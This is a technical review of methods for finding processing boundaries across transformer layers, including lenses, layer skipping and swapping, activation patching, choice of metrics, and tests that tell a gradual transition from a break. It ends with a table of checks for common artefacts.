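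In other experiments, the Qwen lens worked on multilingual prompts, finding and changing intermediate concepts, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed. Nanda thinks these failures could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model. On factual questions with several steps, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda thinks this happened because the questions were easy and used closely related pairs such as France and Paris. The simpler explanation that the Claude data ruled out may therefore still apply to these questions in Qwen.

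A self-described beginner tested the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 and found that it did worse than the logit lens. In the version with 124 million parameters, it ranked the model's own next token lower at all 11 layers tested. In the version with 355 million, it did worse at 22 of 23 layers. It was also worse at predicting the five tokens after the next one, where it should have an advantage.

This is limited evidence against the lens. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the Jacobian lens predicts the next token poorly even in Claude. The models are also tiny by current standards and may do little of the silent multi-step reasoning the lens was designed for. The beginner fitted the lens on 30 texts, later 150, instead of 1,000, but this is a less convincing explanation because Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough to beat both other lenses on Claude. The poor prediction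 of later tokens is harder to discount, and the lens may need a larger model to work.

When the beginner left out the first 32 tokens of each fitting text in these tests, the average median rank of the correct token in the early layers improved from 8,320 to 408. The extremely long hidden states of first tokens may have unusual Jacobians that distort the lens's average. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that Anthropic's published code skips the first 16 positions for a similar reason.

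The most useful finding from the GPT-2 tests is that ranking favors common tokens. The learned bias in GPT-2's final LayerNorm raises or lowers each token's score by a fixed amount on every text, and these amounts had a correlation of 0.66 with log token frequency. Much of both lenses' apparent success at the first layer came from this bias. Removing it worsened the correct token's median rank there from 43 to 910 with the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 with the Jacobian lens.

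This effect can be large. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and the nth most common one occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/n, as is roughly true of words in ordinary text. A "lens" that ignores the hidden state and always lists tokens by frequency gives the correct token a median rank of about 170, compared with about 25,000 for random guessing. A median rank of 170 in an early layer can therefore look like the beginning of a prediction even when the lens's output contains no information about the text.

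Gurnee and colleagues measure persistence by comparing the real order of positions with a shuffled one. A lens that always ranked "the" first would repeat its top token equally often in both, so it would not count as persistent. Their next-token accuracy curve has no such control and would be easier to interpret alongside a baseline that uses only token frequency.

Newer versions of the lens could help settle whether the early layers are empty. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes the J++-lens, which sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and gives less weight to clusters with incoherent readouts. It also changes how the Jacobians are computed, to reduce noise. If the workspace started at an earlier layer with this lens, the original position would partly reflect the averaging. The comparison would need care, because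 the J++-lens learns its weights from tasks with known intermediate steps. Researchers could run the comparison on open models, and *jspace lenses* already provides ordinary Jacobian lenses for five of them.

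## Testing whether a boundary belongs to the model

The test with blended country names altered Claude's input and found a change inside the model without a lens. Researchers can also alter the layers themselves, by skipping, swapping or patching them, and see what effect this has. These methods need no vocabulary readout at intermediate layers, so representation drift and lens training can't produce their results. But researchers still choose what to insert and what to measure, and these choices can move or create a boundary.

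### What each intervention can show

A researcher can skip layer l by setting h(l+1) = h(l), which removes that layer's update and leaves the other layers in place. If the output changes, it depended on the update. If it doesn't, the update may be irrelevant to this text, or later layers may have compensated for the loss.

Swapping means running two adjacent layers in the opposite order. When updates are small, the order matters only as much as each layer's update affects the other's. If either update would change the other by 10 per cent, a swap changes each by about that much, while skipping a layer removes its entire update. A model can therefore tolerate a swap even if the two layers do quite different things, as long as both make small updates.

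Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. If this makes the second run's output match the first's, that state carried the information that distinguishes the two runs.

A large effect from any of these interventions shows that a layer matters, but not that it does a different kind of work from its neighbours. Better evidence for a change in kind is that interventions on the layers after a boundary still affect one outcome but no longer affect another. If those layers were only taking smaller steps, both effects should weaken.

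### Skipping layers in Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues found such a contrast when they investigated the bends in their norm and cosine curves. They skipped each of the model's 80 layers in turn on ten GSM8K problems and measured how much the updates of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed later updates, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Yet layers in both halves mattered about equally for the model's output.

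Csordás and colleagues then picked a position in the text, skipped a layer only for tokens up to that position, and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network now had barely any effect, except for a few layers at the top. They conclude that the second half refines the prediction for the current token and computes little that later tokens reuse.

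Some decline with depth is unavoidable in this test. A change at an earlier token can reach later tokens only through attention in the layers above it, so skipping the last layer at earlier positions can't affect later tokens. If every layer passed on the same amount of information, half the effect would remain at layer 40 and a quarter at layer 60. The measured effect is close to zero for most of the second half, so this built-in decline doesn't fully explain the drop. Small updates in those layers don't explain it either, because skipping the same layers still changes the current prediction.

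In another experiment, they replaced one token's hidden state at a given layer with an uninformative average. On an arithmetic prompt, every token mattered until about the middle of the network and had little effect after that. The boundary therefore seems to mark the depth at which tokens largely stop exchanging information. For the months task in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, Haim and McNamee placed a similar transition at about two-thirds of the depth, so the depth of the transition may depend on the task or the method.

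The contrast also appears in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, and in the instruction-tuned 70B model. It is weaker in the Qwen 3 models. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seem to work independently of each other, and later tokens start to use their results only around layer 40. A boundary at half the depth is therefore not a general property of transformers.

The sample of ten problems is a weakness, even with the maximum taken over tokens and prompts. If a late layer stores something for later tokens in one problem out of twenty, a random sample of ten would include such a problem only 40 per cent of the time. The results are good evidence of what the second half usually does on these problems, but weaker evidence that it never computes anything reusable.

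### Four stages from deletion and swapping

Lad and colleagues skipped each layer and swapped each adjacent pair of layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They measured the KL divergence from the normal output and how often the top-ranked token stayed the same. Intervening on the first layer severely disrupted the output of every model, as did swapping the last two layers in some models. Interventions on the middle layers had much less effect. Overall, they report that the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original top-1 accuracy.

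"The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs: Stages of Inference?" proposes that language models process text in four stages across their layers. Detokenization combines word pieces and neighbouring words into units. Feature engineering builds up information about their meaning, prediction ensembling turns that information into candidates for the next token, and residual sharpening removes the unlikely candidates.

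Deletion and swapping support only part of this scheme. They distinguish the two ends of the network from the middle, but the models tolerate these interventions on both sides of the proposed boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling. The evidence for that boundary comes from other measures. A probe for the meaning of ambiguous words does best in the middle layers. At around the same depth, the logit lens starts to approach the final prediction, and "prediction neurons", which raise the scores of particular tokens, begin to appear. But Lad and colleagues identify these neurons by multiplying their output weights by the unembedding matrix, which the logit lens also uses. Representation drift could therefore hide earlier prediction neurons and make both changes appear later than they occur.

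Swapping layers also did less damage than deleting them, which Lad and colleagues take as a sign that some layers can work in either order. But layers that make only small updates would produce the same result, whatever those updates do. A more direct test of the middle boundary would be whether swapping two layers on opposite sides of it does more harm than swapping two on the same side.

Some interventional evidence supports the last stage. When Lad and colleagues ran blocks of five layers twice, repeating late blocks lowered the entropy of the final prediction more than repeating early ones. They acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate, that several stages may coexist in one layer, and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

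### Moving a sentiment state into an exam question

Gupta and colleagues used patching to test a boundary they had found with the tuned lens. On questions with fixed answer options, the lens suggests that a model first moves the valid options to the top of its ranking and then chooses between them. They define the transition layer as the first layer where the valid options fill the top places. These options are the four answer letters for MMLU exam questions, and "positive" and "negative" for film reviews.

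The patching test took the hidden state at the position where the model is about to classify a review and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an exam question. In Pythia 6.9B, the model still answered with a letter after patches at early layers, but past a certain depth it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. The average transition layer from the lens closely matched the depth of this switch in GPT2-XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B. This is good evidence that the lens detected something the models use.

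In Llama 3 8B, the lens placed the transition too late. Gupta and colleagues found that "neutral", which was not an option, ranked near the top for film reviews in the middle layers. For exam questions, three of the four answer letters ranked in the top four, sometimes with a lower-case letter in the remaining place. The model had therefore narrowed down the type of answer well before its output met the strict definition. The error seems to come more from the threshold than from the lens. A looser rule might fix it, but would need testing on a model that wasn't used to design the rule.

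The patching curve had to switch somewhere. A patch before the first layer changes nothing if both prompts end with the same token, and a patch after the last layer replaces the prediction completely. Only the depth and steepness of the switch are informative. The switch shows where the last position has stored the type of answer, but it doesn't show that the model starts choosing between the options only after that. Patching between two exam questions with different correct letters would test this. If the letter changed at the same depth as the type of answer, there would be little reason to separate the two phases.

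### A lens result that patching partly confirms

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) studied what happens when all the examples in a prompt have the same label. A model might see eight descriptions labelled "cat" and then have to classify a description of a dog. All six models tested, with up to 8 billion parameters, got at most 12 per cent of such items right.

In the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on nearly all dog items at layers 9 to 11. By layer 14, this share had fallen to zero with the misleading examples, compared with 49 per cent in the control with balanced labels. Liu concludes that the model encodes the correct answer and later layers override it.

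To test this, Liu replaced attention outputs in the misleading run with those from the control run for the same item. Replacing them at layers 7, 9, 10, 14 and 15 recovered 89 per cent of the gap in the probability of "dog". Layer 14, where the lens shows the override, was the most effective single layer. In Pythia-1B, replacing outputs at three layers recovered 98 per cent (95 per cent interval 84 to 112).

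The patches are evidence that attention in the late layers helps carry the influence of the misleading labels. They show only roughly where the override happens, because patching layer 14 alone recovered only 6.7 per cent in Llama, and three of the five layers come before the lens curve falls.

They also don't establish that the middle layers contain the correct answer. The accuracy score counts only items where "dog" is correct, so a lens that slightly favoured "dog" at those layers, whatever the description, would score 100 per cent. There is reason to suspect this bias because, even in the control, the lens appears twice as accurate in the middle layers as the model is at the end. Liu argues that any bias affects both conditions equally. That would preserve the difference between the conditions, but bias could still explain the high score in both. Applying the lens to items where "cat"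 is correct would help to show whether it does.

### How to score the outcome

A layer's apparent importance depends on how researchers score the model after an intervention. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) compared several scoring methods after removing layers from Llama-3.1-8B and testing it on MMLU. Scores based on the likelihood of the answer options greatly understated the damage. When the model had to write out its answer, removing middle and deep layers substantially reduced performance too. The paper concludes that multi-step reasoning needs the full depth. Compounding errors could also contribute to the drop, since a model that gets each token right 98 per cent of the time completes 50 tokens without an error only 36 per cent of the time.

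*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares the main options for patching. In the standard set-up, the researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and on a corrupted one, such as "The Colosseum is in", then repeats the corrupted run with one activation restored from the clean run. The researcher can measure the outcome as the probability of "Paris", the difference between the logits of "Paris" and "Rome", or the KL divergence from the clean prediction.

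Suppose "Paris" trails "Rome" by 6 logits in the corrupted run and leads by 6 in the clean run, and all other tokens have negligible probability. Restoring layer 10 closes 25 per cent of the gap between the runs, layer 15 closes 50 per cent, and layer 20 closes 75 per cent. Measured by probability, the same three patches recover about 5, 50 and 95 per cent. A steady increase in logits therefore looks like a switch at layer 15 when plotted as a probability.

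Probability also hides components that work against the correct answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than that. They therefore recommend the logit difference.

More recent work adds safeguards for cases where the logit difference misleads. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also reports the difference between the two answers' probabilities, which is easier to compare across prompts that give these answers different total probabilities. In *Test, then Route* (2026), a patch counts as changing the answer only if the two candidate answers together keep at least 30 per cent of the probability. Otherwise, a patch that only disrupted the prediction could count as a success. The fraction of a gap recovered is also unstable when the gap is small. If the clean and corrupted runs differ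 by 0.1 logits, a random shift of 0.5 counts as 500 per cent recovery. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) leaves out pairs with such small gaps.

The choice of metric doesn't always matter. *Weight Patching* (2026) located the components that Llama-3.1-8B uses to follow one kind of instruction, once with KL divergence and once with the similarity of an internal vector. The two maps looked nearly identical, though they were compared by eye and on a single task.

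### What to insert

Skipping a layer sets its update to zero, as the logit lens does with all later updates. Zeroing an update also removes any correction that the layer applies equally to every input. Replacing the update with its average would keep this correction and remove only what varies between inputs. Lad and colleagues chose zero to keep their deletions comparable with their swaps, so some of the damage they measured could come from losing these corrections.

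Patching results depend heavily on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Early studies added random noise to the vectors of important words. Using noise, Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak near layer 16 of GPT-2 XL when the model recalled facts. The peak nearly disappeared when they instead replaced the subject with a similar one, such as another landmark. Across settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. But noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak. For some arithmetic tasks in another model, replacing words produced a sharper one.

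Noise can also disrupt the mechanism under study. On one task, certain attention heads in GPT-2 Small normally place 58 per cent of their attention on the correct name. With noise, they place 26 per cent on the correct name and 21 per cent on the incorrect one. Zhang and Nanda therefore prefer replacing words to adding noise, because replacement produces an ordinary prompt.

Restoring several adjacent layers at once can sharpen a peak further. For windows of three, five and ten layers, Zhang and Nanda found peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. This method also can't locate a boundary more precisely than the width of the window.

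Averages over many facts can hide large differences in depth between them. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used noise and five-layer windows to locate 652 facts in the 28-layer GPT-J. Researchers had used average results to choose layers 4 to 9 for editing, but many facts peaked elsewhere, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

Editing a fact still worked at layers where the fact did not seem to be stored. A standard method that changes the weights of one layer scored 99 per cent on average at layer 6, and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the patching result for each fact raised this only to 94.8 per cent. The layer where restoring a hidden state brings back a fact therefore poorly predicts where an edit will work.

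### States the model would not normally reach

An intervention can give the right answer for the wrong reason if it puts the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. Suppose a model's hidden states never exceed a length of 1, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of the first state with the second coordinate of the second gives (1, 1), which has a length of about 1.41. Grant, Han and colleagues found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that several common methods produce such states. These states are harmless if the difference doesn't affect what later layers compute, but they can activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use.

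In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied the harmful cases by planting hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts, but some interventions activated them. Liu and Chen could turn the pathways off, so they knew which interventions had succeeded only because of the pathways.

An inserted state's distance from natural states was a poor indicator of these false successes. On a task about gendered pronouns, states that worked through a planted pathway were often closer to natural states than those that didn't. Liu and Chen did better by restricting the neurons in later layers to their normal ranges and checking whether the effect remained. This test was unreliable when every neuron in the planted pathway stayed within its normal range.

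*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags patches whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds a threshold, which is 2 by default. This distance measures how far a vector is from the average relative to the natural variation in each direction. Liu and Chen found this measure inconsistent. An ordinary vector with 1,000 independent coordinates has a Mahalanobis distance of about 32, so the default threshold would flag almost every patch unless the software adjusts for the number of coordinates.

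In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on unusual activity in later neurons. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30 per cent on a grammar task for one method, which searches for an effective direction while avoiding those the model is known to use. This dependence therefore seems a more serious problem for optimised interventions than for Gupta and colleagues' method of inserting a complete hidden state, although the inserted state comes from a different prompt than the states around it.

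A simple control is to insert a random vector of the same length. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* uses this control alongside random sets of directions. If the random vector moves the output as much as the real one, the patch probably shows only that the layer is easy to disrupt.

### A line, a sigmoid and a break

Once researchers have a curve from an intervention or a lens, they still have to decide whether it contains a boundary. Instead of judging by eye, they can fit three functions of the layer number l:

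- Straight line: a + b · l
- Sigmoid: a + b / (1 + exp(−(l − m) / s))
- Break: a up to layer m, and a + b after it

In the sigmoid, m is the midpoint and s sets the width, so the middle 80 per cent of the rise takes about 4.4 · s layers. The researcher fits all three functions to one set of prompts and compares their errors on another. The data should be split by prompt rather than by layer, because neighbouring layers process the same texts and share much of their random error.

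A simulated example shows the limits of this test. The true curve is a smooth sigmoid that rises from 10 to 90 per cent over one-twentieth of the network's depth. At each layer, the average over the held-out prompts has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The fitting set is large enough that errors in the fitted values are negligible. The table gives each function's root-mean-square error on the held-out prompts.

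| Layers | Values around the middle | Line | Break | Sigmoid | Break beats sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.00, 0.02, 0.98, 1.00 | 0.245 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 37% of the time |
| 24 | 0.00, 0.14, 0.86, 1.00 | 0.235 | 0.063 | 0.050 | 3% of the time |
| 80 | 0.16, 0.37, 0.63, 0.84 | 0.233 | 0.080 | 0.050 | Almost never |

With 12 layers, the whole rise falls between two neighbouring layers. The break fits almost as well as the true curve, and many researchers would choose it because it has one fewer parameter. With 80 layers, the same curve has several points on the slope, so the break fits clearly worse. Measuring only every sixth or seventh layer of an 80-layer model loses this advantage.

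The test can rule out a break but can't prove one. When s is very small, a sigmoid passes through the same points as a break, so a break can never fit better than the best sigmoid, however good the data. The most useful result is therefore the range of widths that fit the data. If every width in that range spans several layers, the change is gradual. If the range includes widths below one layer, the data can't distinguish a break from a steep slope.

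Which curve fits better also depends on the measurement scale. In the example where a token gains 0.5 logits per layer, the sigmoid fits better if the researcher plots probability, and the straight line fits better on log-odds. A rise within a single layer would appear on both scales. Researchers should also fit each prompt separately, since averaging across prompts can hide breaks.

### An interval for the transition layer

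Papers often report a transition layer as a single number with no margin of error. Researchers can estimate this margin by drawing a new set of prompts from the original set, with repeats allowed, and locating the transition again. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results form an interval.

This interval describes the average location of the transition, which can be much more certain than its location on any one prompt. If the location varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 6 layers, the interval extends about 1.2 layers either side of the average with 100 prompts, and about 4.3 layers with ten. Individual prompts still range over more than 20 layers. Both the interval and this range matter to an engineer who wants to remove layers, because the model has to work on every prompt.

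Prompts that share examples or a template aren't independent, so researchers should resample them in groups. Liu grouped prompts by the random seed that set the order of the examples, resampled the groups 5,000 times, and also tested the selected layers of Pythia-1B on held-out seeds. One of the four held-out groups overlapped with the seeds from an earlier search over layers. The other three gave recoveries of 95, 95 and 104 per cent, so the result doesn't depend on the overlap. Liu notes that intervals from this resampling may be slightly too narrow with only 10 to 20 groups.

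Testing whether a boundary depends on the training seed requires separately trained copies of the model, which few studies have. Claims about language models in general also require several model families. Suppose three models have transitions at 45, 50 and 70 per cent of their depth. The mean is 55 per cent, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 22 to 88 per cent. These three models would not show where the boundary usually lies, however precisely researchers measured it in each one.

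### Checks for each artefact

| Possible artefact | Check |
|---|---|
| Softmax or threshold turns steady growth into a jump | Plot log-odds, and vary the threshold |
| Growing vector length | Plot angles and vector lengths alongside distances |
| A few outlier dimensions or very long first-token vectors | Repeat without them |
| Representation drift | Compare the logit lens with a map trained for each layer |
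| A trained lens falls back on common words | Train a control lens without the hidden state, or on shuffled targets |
| Only the model's confidence changes | Fit a temperature at each layer, and compare token ranks |
| Architecture alone produces the pattern | Repeat on an untrained model |
| Averaging hides or creates a jump | Fit each prompt separately |
| Too few layers to tell a slope from a break | Measure every layer, and report an interval for the width |
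| An intervention merely disrupts the model | Insert a random vector of equal length, and try a different natural replacement |
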